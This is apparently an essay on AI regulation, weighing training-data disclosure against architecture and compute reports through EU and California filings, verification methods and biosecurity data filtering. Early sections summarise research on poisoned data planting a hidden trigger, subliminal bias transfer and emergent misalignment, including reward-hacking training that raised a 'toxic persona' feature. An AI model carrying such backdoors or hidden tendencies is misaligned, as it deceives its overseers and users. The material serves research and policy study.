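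In reinforcement learning, scores alone can pass a judge's preference to a student model. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write numbers or invented syllables, which a judge with a favorite animal then scored. Each student saw only its own text and the scores. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the student's preference shifted detectably towards the judge's animal. Removing the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favorites eliminated the effect.

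The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7% between students with opposing judges, often with no clear change in the students' answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. But in further experiments with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, undesirable tendencies did appear in the students' answers.

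Some hidden influence can be detected in the text. Draganov and colleagues found that a teacher model's answers to ordinary questions could pass a bias to other model families even after filtering. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found subtle traces of the bias in those answers, which people and AI judges could often identify. Access to the data would help an investigator in such a case, but a reader would learn almost nothing from a list of number sequences.

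### Narrow data with broad effects

Training data may have effects that are not obvious from its content. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. A disclosure that described the data as programming examples would be accurate but would give little warning of this effect.

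The same training data can affect models very differently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared the effects of training on insecure and secure code in 12 open models, with two seeds for all but one model. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, became more misaligned with insecure code in both runs. Three did so in only one run, and the other seven showed no such effect. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters each gave different results, so size alone doesn't explain the variation.

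*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that different learning schedules didn't produce clearly better-behaved models at a similar training loss, which suggests that the schedule has little effect on emergent misalignment. But a model's internal signals before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards, so a regulator would want access to the original model to anticipate the effect of the data.

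Small details of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but largely because of differences in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, the quick recovery largely disappeared. Few disclosures would report response length.

A single misalignment score can also hide differences between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment often had very different mixes of these behaviours. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet an internal feature associated with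 a "toxic persona" was more active than in the comparison model.

### A few hundred documents

One study supports Betker's emphasis on data but also shows a weakness in data disclosure. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents planted in the training data could give a language model a hidden behaviour. Models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters needed about the same number, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The behaviour was harmless (the model produced gibberish in response to a particular phrase), and the result may not extend to more complex behaviours or much larger models.

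This behaviour therefore depended on the data rather than model size, as Betker would predict. But if a corpus contains 260 billion tokens and the average document has 1,000, 250 documents are about one in a million. A summary that lists sources and their shares would look the same with or without them. Even someone with the full corpus would have to know what to search for to find them.

### Naming the models behind the data

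These results show that a description of a dataset's content can be a poor guide to its effects. "Ten thousand sequences of three-digit numbers" could describe a harmless dataset or one that passes on a strong bias. Nief and colleagues found that even the random seed used to generate the numbers strongly influenced the transfer, more than the seed used to train the student did. To judge the risk, a regulator needs to know at least which model produced the data and which model learned from them.

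The European Commission's template for public summaries already covers part of this. Its section on synthetic data asks providers to name the models they used to generate training data, so the data disclosure also includes some information about models. A regulator can use these names to identify distillation, look up the teacher model's known faults, and ask whether the teacher and student share a base model.

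The field covers models that generate data, so it could miss a model that only selected examples or scored attempts. A fuller version would also name such models and the base model from which training started. A name is also less informative when the teacher is the company's own unreleased model, since outsiders have no test results to look up.

A model's ancestry matters most in the subliminal learning experiments, and an ordinary architecture report would not reveal it either. Two Pythia models can have the same layers and number of parameters but different initial parameter values. A regulator who wants to trace inherited behaviour needs a record of which models each new model descended from and learned from, whether that record is part of a data report or a model report.

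## Checking that a data disclosure is detailed and true

In experiments, researchers found that models trained on the same documents were alike, but a regulator usually has only the developer's description of the documents. For most large models, the main public description is now the summary required by the EU, so how much outsiders can infer from the data depends largely on how detailed that summary is.

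### The EU template, field by field

The European Commission's template covers data from every stage of training. For each type of data, the provider ticks one of three size bands, which two cut-offs separate:

| Type of data | Lowest band ends at | Highest band starts above |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 billion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Audio and video (each) | 10,000 hours | 1 million hours |

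For text, the provider may instead give an approximate size in another unit. Datasets that keep changing may be left out of the estimate.

The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000. If a model with 100 billion parameters made one pass through a corpus in that band, its training compute could be anywhere from 6 × 10^20 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The highest band is more useful because it sets a minimum. By the 6ND formula, one pass through 10 trillion tokens puts a model over the EU's 10^25 threshold if it has more than about 167 billion active parameters. But a regulator can draw that conclusion only if it knows the number of parameters.

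The template requires providers to name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that they used. For a provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the cut-off is 300 billion tokens, so it could leave a 200-billion-token collection of biology papers unnamed and describe it only in general terms. That is a serious gap for anyone worried about biological risks, where specialised data matter most.

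The provider has to give even less detail about private data. For data licensed from rightsholders, it states only whether it has licences and which types of data they cover. It names other private datasets only if they are publicly known. For user data, the provider describes the services that collected it.

For websites that the provider scraped, the template requires the crawler's name and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of site, and a list of the 10% of domains that supplied the most content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list doesn't have to show how much text came from each domain. It also leaves out pages obtained through Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, because the archive counts as a public dataset.

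The Commission says that providers need not disclose the "exact mix and composition" of their sources. Providers describe how they removed illegal content, but not how they selected data to make the model more capable. The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, and it designed the summary to support the enforcement of rights, research, and checks on the diversity of the data, not to predict what a model can do.

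The confidential documentation under Annex XI should contain more, including the number of data points and how the provider selected them, but the law doesn't expressly require it to state each source's share of the data.

### Two corpora with the same summary

Suppose two developers each train on 12 trillion tokens from the same three public datasets:

| Source | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
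| Web pages | 9.6 trillion tokens (80%) | 4.8 trillion tokens (40%) |
| Computer code | 1.2 trillion tokens (10%) | 4.8 trillion tokens (40%) |
| Scientific papers | 1.2 trillion tokens (10%) | 2.4 trillion tokens (20%) |

Both developers tick "more than 10 trillion tokens" and name the same three datasets, so their summaries can be identical even though the second model was trained on four times as much code and twice as much science as the first.

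Published experiments suggest how much such a difference can matter. In *DoReMi*, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained models with 8 billion parameters on different proportions of the Pile's 22 sources. Their method raised the share of general web pages from about 11% to 61% and reduced the shares of most specialised sources. Average test accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points, and the model matched the original mixture's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps. In *RegMix*, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 64 mixtures using models with 1 billion parameters. The best and worst models differed by 14.6 points on a test of predicting a passage's last word. These models are small by current standards, and the gap between models trained on corpora A and B could be larger or smaller.

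Filtering can matter as much as proportions. FineWeb-Edu and C4 are both filtered versions of Common Crawl, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues' Mamba model did far better on MMLU when trained on FineWeb-Edu. A developer that downloaded either dataset would name it. But the template doesn't treat a filtered collection as a new dataset, so a developer that did equivalent filtering itself could describe either one as Common Crawl with "quality filtering".

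This result is some of the best evidence that data shape behaviour, and the public summary could miss the difference that produced it.

### Filings in Europe

The summaries were slow to appear. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future complained in December 2025 that OpenAI and Google had released new models with only very brief descriptions of their data. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found five documents to assess, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Four were labelled as summaries, and the fifth was a similar Microsoft document that may not have been meant as one.

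The researchers scored each document on up to 242 criteria, such as whether the provider gave a contact address or named its crawler. They gave each criterion a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted the scores by importance. "Transparency" measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" measures whether people can find, understand and act on it.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
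|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

A provider can score high by filling in the form well, even if it reveals little. Bria AI reported that it used only licensed data, for which the template requires little detail, and scored 100% for transparency on every section about data sources. The researchers also worked from the published documents, so their scores don't measure whether a well-written summary is true.

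Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. The template requires a summary by the time a model goes on the market. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group behind the study, reported on 7 August that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most also did not say which version of Common Crawl they used, so nobody can look up the pages it contained.

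By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the group could find none, though that count is preliminary because one summary can sometimes cover several models. Among the 64 graded summaries, those from small open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative did best. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI got more than a C+ for transparency, so the regulator would learn least about many of the models it most needs to understand.

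The group graded OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. OpenAI ticked the highest size band for text, images, audio and video. It named only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and gave no version. It described categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals" instead of listing domains. When asked whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, it added a box marked "Other" instead of ticking yes or no, and wrote about its partnerships.

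OpenAI also applied the disclosures to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If later releases receive further training, readers can't tell from this document what changed.

Even finding the documents takes work. Maynard, who compared the filings on a personal blog, notes that there is no official registry and that providers publish wherever and in whatever format they choose. *Recommendations* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) proposes a central portal and more structured questions. Both would make summaries easier to compare, but neither would reveal the data mix unless the Commission also asked for it.

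### Filings in California

California's AB 2013 covers similar topics with less structure. Its 12 topics include the number of data points, which developers may give as a range, and how the data serve the system's purpose. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's filing groups the data for all its systems into broad sources: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A reader can't tell which data went into a particular model. xAI's filing also uses broad groups.

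In its California disclosure, OpenAI reported that it began collecting data around 2018, but its European summary for GPT-6 Astra gives the collection period for crawled data as about March 2013 to May 2026. The starting dates may refer to different things, since OpenAI was founded in 2015 and could have obtained older crawls from someone else, but outsiders have no way to check.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) calls the early filings vague and notes that copyright holders can't tell from OpenAI's whether their work was included. Orr also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found in December 2025 that the composition of training data was among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. The companies' average score in the Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, although the researchers had changed the questions and the set of companies.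 The Index also found companies secretive about training compute, so their reluctance to disclose isn't confined to data.

Orr's main criticism is that even a much more detailed list of contents would not provide accountability. Such a list shows what is in a dataset but not why the developer chose it, how the crawler selected pages, or which alternatives the developer rejected. These omissions matter to someone who wants to contest the choices, but less for predicting a model's behaviour, because a model learns from the documents and not from the reasons for choosing them. When a regulator can't see the documents, however, the selection rules are the best substitute, and current disclosures mostly leave them out.

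### Trade secrets and free speech

More detailed public disclosure would face legal obstacles, at least in the United States. A trade secret, as LawAI explains, is information that a company has kept from competitors and that is valuable because they don't have it. AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in January, the company asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing the law against it while its lawsuit continued. It made three constitutional arguments:

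- Forcing it to publish trade secrets takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.
- Requiring it to publish information about its data compels speech, contrary to the First Amendment.
- The law is too vague about which datasets it covers and how much detail developers must give.

The property argument relies on a premise much like Betker's. xAI told the court that models are only as good as their training, and the training only as good as the data. A model that learns from sources its rivals lack can respond "in unique ways", which gives its developer an advantage. If this is right, data is more informative to a regulator, but developers also have a stronger reason to keep it secret.

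Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March. In his order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he faulted xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He did not finally decide whether the law is valid. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires a likelihood of success.

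Much of the appeal is about how strictly the courts should review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Bernal had treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which gets a more lenient test. xAI argued in its opening brief that California's only stated interest was "consumer curiosity", which the lower court itself had considered insufficient, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied that the facts help consumers choose between products, which it called "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting a relaxed standard for accurate information about commercial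 products.

Against the trade-secret claim, California argues that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI responds that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. California's position is reasonable for a consumer law, but it would be much harder to defend for a law that required the exact data mix, the filters and the order of training. A disclosure detailed enough to predict a model's behaviour from would probably reveal the information that developers have the best claim to protect.

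At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could nullify other AI transparency laws, so a rule requiring developers to publish their architecture or compute might also be at risk.

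Confidential reporting avoids part of the problem, because rivals don't see the information. But journalists, researchers and rightsholders can't check it either, so the regulator has to find out whether it is true.

### Testing whether data claims are true

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes the most complete method, a proof of training data. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run containing the data in order, the code and settings, the random seed, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. A verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for each, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. The verifier can also check the model's loss on text that the developer claims to have used in an interval. A model briefly fits recent training data unusually well, so if the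 developer really used that text, the loss on it should dip at the next checkpoint.

Spot checks catch large lies more easily than small ones. Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats ten of them, chosen at random. If the developer lied about the data in 300 intervals, the chance of catching at least one lie is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If it lied about only one, the chance is 1%. Repeating a run on different chips gives slightly different numbers, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches, and a dishonest developer might hide changes within that tolerance.

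The verifier needs the architecture, the optimiser and its settings to repeat any part of the training. A regulator that accepted verified data disclosures in place of architecture reports would therefore still need the architecture to check them. No current law requires this kind of verification.

Membership tests need less cooperation. They check whether a given text was in the training data, usually by measuring whether the model predicts it suspiciously well. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) applied several of these tests to Pythia models, whose training data are public. In most settings, the tests did barely better than guessing. Membership is hard to detect because large models are often trained on each text only once or a few times, and because new text may closely resemble the training text. Some earlier tests had succeeded because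 they compared older training texts with newer texts from outside the training data, so they were detecting the date rather than membership.

Even a somewhat better test would raise too many false alarms. Suppose a developer used 100 of 10,000 books, and a test flags 30% of those 100 but also 5% of the other 9,900. The test would flag 30 books correctly and 495 incorrectly.

Stronger evidence exists when a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word. The passage was almost certainly in its training data, although it may have come from a copy on another site. A publisher can also get stronger evidence by writing 1,000 random sentences and putting one of them, chosen at random, on its website. If the model later predicts that sentence better than the other 999, the probability of this happening by chance is one in 1,000. But the publisher has to plan ahead and needs access to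 the model's probabilities. A negative result from either method doesn't prove that the developer left the text out of the training data.

These methods test for particular texts and don't measure the overall mix of training data. One partial exception uses the tokenizer, which records the most common combinations of characters in the text used to build it. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase et al., 2024) used this record to estimate that about 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English. This is only indirect evidence of the model's training data, because a developer can train the tokenizer and the model on different mixtures.

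A regulator with access to the whole corpus could check the mix with a small random sample. If 40% of the corpus is code, a sample of 1,000 passages will usually give an estimate within 3 percentage points of that. Such a sample would probably miss rare items, though. If a corpus of 250 million documents includes 250 planted ones, a random sample of 1,000 documents has about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. The regulator must also establish that the corpus it received is the one the developer used.

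The EU's AI Office has legal powers but limited capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Under the Commission's notice, the Office may verify that a provider filled in the template correctly, but it won't check work by work whether the provider used specific content. Mätzler reports that the Office has set up a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, which may be more likely than an inspection to expose a false summary.

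Lawsuits are another way to check a disclosure. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me". Unlike an ordinary reader of a public summary, the opposing side had a strong incentive to look for gaps and a court that could press Meta for answers.

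### Testing whether compute claims are true

Training compute leaves more evidence outside the developer's control than training data does. Training a very large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the chip manufacturer, the data centre's owner and the electricity supplier may all have records of their sale or use. Outsiders can use such information to estimate the most compute a developer could have used.

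Suppose a data centre supplies 100 megawatts to chips like Nvidia's H100, each of which draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. The site can run about 71,000 chips. If they achieve 40% of their peak for 100 days, the total is

71,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

An outsider could therefore reject a claim that someone trained a model with 10^27 FLOP at this site in 100 days. But a run of 10^25 FLOP would take only 4% of the site's capacity over that period, or four days, and nobody can tell from the electricity bill whether the power went to training or to serving customers. Energy and chip counts are useful for ruling out very large runs, but they are poor evidence that a developer stayed below the EU threshold.

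Cloud records are more precise. A cloud company knows which customer rented which chips and for how long, but it may not know how efficiently the customer used them. The same number of chip-hours gives 2.5 times as much compute at 50% of peak speed as at 20%. A customer can also split a run between several providers, or use the same chips for experiments that the legal count excludes. The largest developers often own their data centres or are part of the company that owns them, and then the records aren't independent.

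In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes closing some of these gaps by having chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints with the developer's training transcript and track chip sales to prevent training on undeclared hardware. The system would verify data and compute together, since the transcript contains both. It would require changes to the chips' software and cooperation from manufacturers, and no regulator has such a system in place.

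### What an outsider can check today

| Claim | Available check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer published a complete summary | Read it against the template | Whether the contents are true |
| A named crawler visited a website | The site owner's server logs | Whether the developer trained on the pages |
| The developer used a particular text | Word-for-word output, or a planted sentence | Texts that leave no detectable trace |
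| The developer did not use a particular text | None that is reliable | Almost everything |
| Each source made up a stated share of the data | Clues from a published tokenizer | The model's actual mix |
| The model has a stated architecture and size | Inspect the model, if its parameters are public | Closed models |
| Training took a stated amount of compute | Upper limits from chips and power | The exact figure, and whether it is below a threshold |

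When a model's parameters are public, its architecture report is easier to verify than its compute or data report. For closed models, outsiders cannot fully check any of the three reports. Compute is still easier to check than training data, because a cloud company or electricity supplier can contradict a developer's compute figure without seeing its secrets, while the developer may be the only party that knows the full mix of its training data.

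## Choosing reports for a given purpose: worked cases

A novelist looking for her book in the training data, a regulator deciding whom to supervise and an investigator tracing a fault need different facts, and a data disclosure that satisfies one of them may be useless to another. In each case, the disclosure can replace architecture or compute reports only if it is detailed enough to answer the person's question, someone other than the developer can check it, and the other reports would add nothing to the answer.

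### Searching for one work

Suppose the novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her latest book. The architecture and compute reports can't tell her.

A writer who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book needs an entry for the book itself, or for the file or web page that contained it. "Books" is too broad a category, and even a domain name isn't enough, because the crawler may have skipped the page or a filter may have removed it later. The name of a public dataset would be enough if the developer also gave the version and listed what it had removed, since she could then search a copy. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names Common Crawl without a version, so it wouldn't help her. A regulator with access to the full corpus could also run a search service that let people check for single works without publishing the rest.

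Developers have little reason to falsely admit training on a book, so an admission is easy to believe, but a denial is harder to trust. A long word-for-word passage from the book in the model's output could disprove a denial, but only a search of the actual training corpus could confirm it. Data disclosure is therefore the right report for finding out whether a book was used, although current public summaries are rarely detailed enough.

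### Assigning duties before training ends

A regulator that wants extra precautions in place before a powerful model exists can't wait to test the finished model. Under the EU's rule, it needs to know whether training compute will exceed 10^25 FLOP. It can't work that out from a list of the planned datasets, because compute also depends on the model's size.

How precise the compute figure must be depends on how close the model is to the threshold. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report, uses the EU's hardware method. In one stage of training a small related model, 16 chips ran for 10,674 seconds at 30% of their peak speed, which gives

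16 × 10,674 seconds × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.30 ≈ 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP

All the stages for the largest model came to about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer used measured efficiency for each stage, which gave a total 2.2 times as high as assuming 30% throughout. An error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of the line, but this one was nowhere near it. Even if the chips had run at full speed for all 88,000 chip-hours, the total would have been 7.1 × 10^23, about a fourteenth of the threshold. A cloud company could confirm that upper limit from the type of chip and the hours alone. (The developer seems to have started from an existing model, so a regulator would have to consider that model's compute too.)

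Hardware reports can give even earlier warning. The revoked US executive order of 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, including any with fast internal networks and a peak of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of its peak, such a cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the order's main threshold. The government would therefore have known who could cross that threshold before anyone tried.

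The main alternative is to test the model during training. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers run quick evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by time, compute or stage of development. These tests could reveal a dangerous ability that the compute figure does not indicate. The chairs who led the drafting wrote, in a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had expected the strictest duties to cover only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models may soon exceed 10^25 FLOP, and suggested that the Commission explore thresholds based partly on capabilities.

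Data disclosure does not meet the first condition in this case. A compute report is enough to apply a compute threshold, but early capability tests are better for finding out whether a model above or below the threshold should be subject to the extra duties.

### Dangerous biological knowledge

Data disclosure has a much better chance of replacing other reports when a regulator fears that a model could tell someone how to make a biological weapon. If the training data contain nothing on the subject, the model's design might hardly matter.

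*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter transformers with the same architecture on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the data. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. These made up 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

The team then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam that uses fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The unfiltered model got about half the questions right, while guessing would get a quarter. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, which scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them. Their general abilities showed no apparent decline. They also withstood up to 10,000 updates of further training on about 300 million tokens of related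 text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pre-training could withstand.

This experiment is the strongest evidence that the content of the training data can determine whether a model has a capability. But every model in it had the same design and size, so it can't show that a regulator could do without knowing them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained transformers with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. At the largest size, removing medical documents left the model about as good at predicting medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual medical tokens, wherever they occurred, left it about as good as one trained on unfiltered data with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Both filters had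 more effect on larger models.

Two developers could therefore both report truthfully that they had filtered out medical content, even though one filter was over 200 times as strong as the other by this measure. Filters that remove whole documents also miss medical passages in documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from snippets in English documents.

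Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar trend in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They built models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory results. For viral proteins, the correlation between predictions and results rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest. It rose by 0.071 in the filtered models, even though they had been trained on no viral proteins. A regulator who knew only what data the developer had removed would not know how much the filtered models had improved.

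### Where filtering falls short

Further training can restore a capability that data filtering removed. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of even their largest model with about $80 of computing. They also estimate that someone with suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap but think the data may be the main obstacle, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. If a model's parameters are public, anyone can train it further, and a report on the original training data won't cover that later training.

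A user can also supply the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models could use it. Adding a second safeguard after pre-training helped, but no combination they tested resisted both further training and a supplied passage.

The training method matters too. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text, interspersed with reversed updates that made the models worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of further training to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. A reader who saw only a list of datasets might conclude that the medical text had taught the model medicine, when it was used to do the opposite. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to a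 set of parameters, which the developer can erase after training. An honest data disclosure would still include the dangerous text, even if the finished model had lost the knowledge.

These results concern knowledge, and filtering seems to work less well on tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can learn toxicity from many sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

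A regulator would need to know a data filter's rules, the share of text it removed at each stage, and its error rate before relying on it. Suppose one token in 10,000 in a 10-trillion-token corpus belongs to a dangerous text. A filter that catches 99% of these tokens still leaves 10 million. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the large developers that mentioned such filtering in 2025 gave no precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms to future work.

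A regulator with access to the real corpus could check a filter fairly cheaply. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took 80 chips about a day and a half, or roughly $12,000 at the hourly price that Maiwald and colleagues use. If the cost grew in proportion to corpus size, a 10-trillion-token corpus would cost about $200,000 to filter.

A detailed, verified account of training data filtering could justify presuming that a model lacks specific knowledge. A large model would still need testing, especially if it can search the web or if anyone can download and retrain it.

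### Rules for biological data

The 2023 executive order set a lower compute threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Whether a model met it depended on both its training data and its compute, so neither report could replace the other. The order gave no percentage for "primarily".

Many specialised models would have fallen below even the lower threshold. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 315 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of the lower threshold.

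Newer proposals would control the data directly. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five levels by how much they might contribute to dangerous abilities. Most data belong at level 0 and carry no restrictions. Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Levels 2 and 3 cover properties such as host range, transmissibility and resistance to treatment, and level 4 covers variants more dangerous than known natural ones. For the most sensitive data, researchers would bring their code to a secure facility instead of downloading the data, and could not take away the parameters of a model trained on high-hazard material.

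The levels could also improve disclosure, because a developer that reported the highest level of data it used would tell a regulator far more than one that reported "scientific papers". However, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme assumes a model's abilities closely match the data it was trained on. Some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will spread or survive, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels cover. If that approach works widely, the levels will need revision.

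Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed governing certain biological data the way institutions handle sensitive health records. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) objects that the proposed access levels might have restricted much of the early research on the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for pathogens causing a major outbreak, but this would help only if officials acted quickly. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes controls on the models as well, with stricter limits on access to riskier tools.

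### Reusing safety tests after a change of architecture

Suppose a developer has tested a transformer thoroughly and then trains a hybrid on the same data. The developer asks to rely on the transformer's test results instead of paying for new outside tests. The regulator needs to know whether the hybrid could be dangerous where the transformer was safe.

The Code of Practice allows such requests in principle. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model at once and demonstrates the safety of the largest. But shared data alone don't qualify a model. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer that uses another model as a safe reference must know enough about that model's "relevant architectural details", abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code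 assumes developers know this about their own models.

The regulator should count only the prompts on which the reference model is safe and the new model isn't. A limit on total disagreement would be a poor test, because reruns of one small transformer can disagree on more than a third of the answers to a multiple-choice exam. A limit loose enough to accept such reruns could also let through a few dangerous changes.

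Let u be the share of prompts on which the reference model gives a dangerous answer, and b the share on which only the new model does. The new model's rate of dangerous answers can be at most u + b. If the regulator accepts a rate of no more than L, it should refuse the request unless the developer can show that

b ≤ L − u

For example, if the limit is 1% and the reference model's rate is 0.4%, b must be no more than 0.6%. A developer that finds no new dangerous answers in n randomly chosen prompts can be 95% confident that b is below about 3/n, so it would need at least 500 prompts to show that b is below 0.6%. If it found one new dangerous answer, it would need about 790.

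The prompts must cover the conditions where the designs are most likely to differ. Olmo Hybrid, for instance, did worse than the Olmo 3 transformer on short inputs but better on long ones. A developer that used only short prompts could conclude that the hybrid was slightly weaker and miss its greater ability to find instructions in a long document. The regulator should also refuse the request if the new model beats the reference on any ability relevant to the risk by more than the usual variation between repeated training runs. Few developers will repeat a large pre-training run to measure that variation, so they may have to estimate it from smaller models.

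These checks are tests of the finished model, so the developer saves money only on slower work, such as trials in which people attempt a task with the model's help. Data disclosure justifies considering a request but not approving it.

### Investigating a deployed model

When a deployed model has caused harm, investigators first need to reproduce the behaviour, which requires the exact version of the model, its system prompt, its tools and a record of the conversation. Changing the system prompt alone can hide a trait, as with the student model that mentioned wolves constantly under one prompt and hardly ever under another. If the fault disappears when the investigators remove a tool or a retrieved document, the training data may not be the cause.

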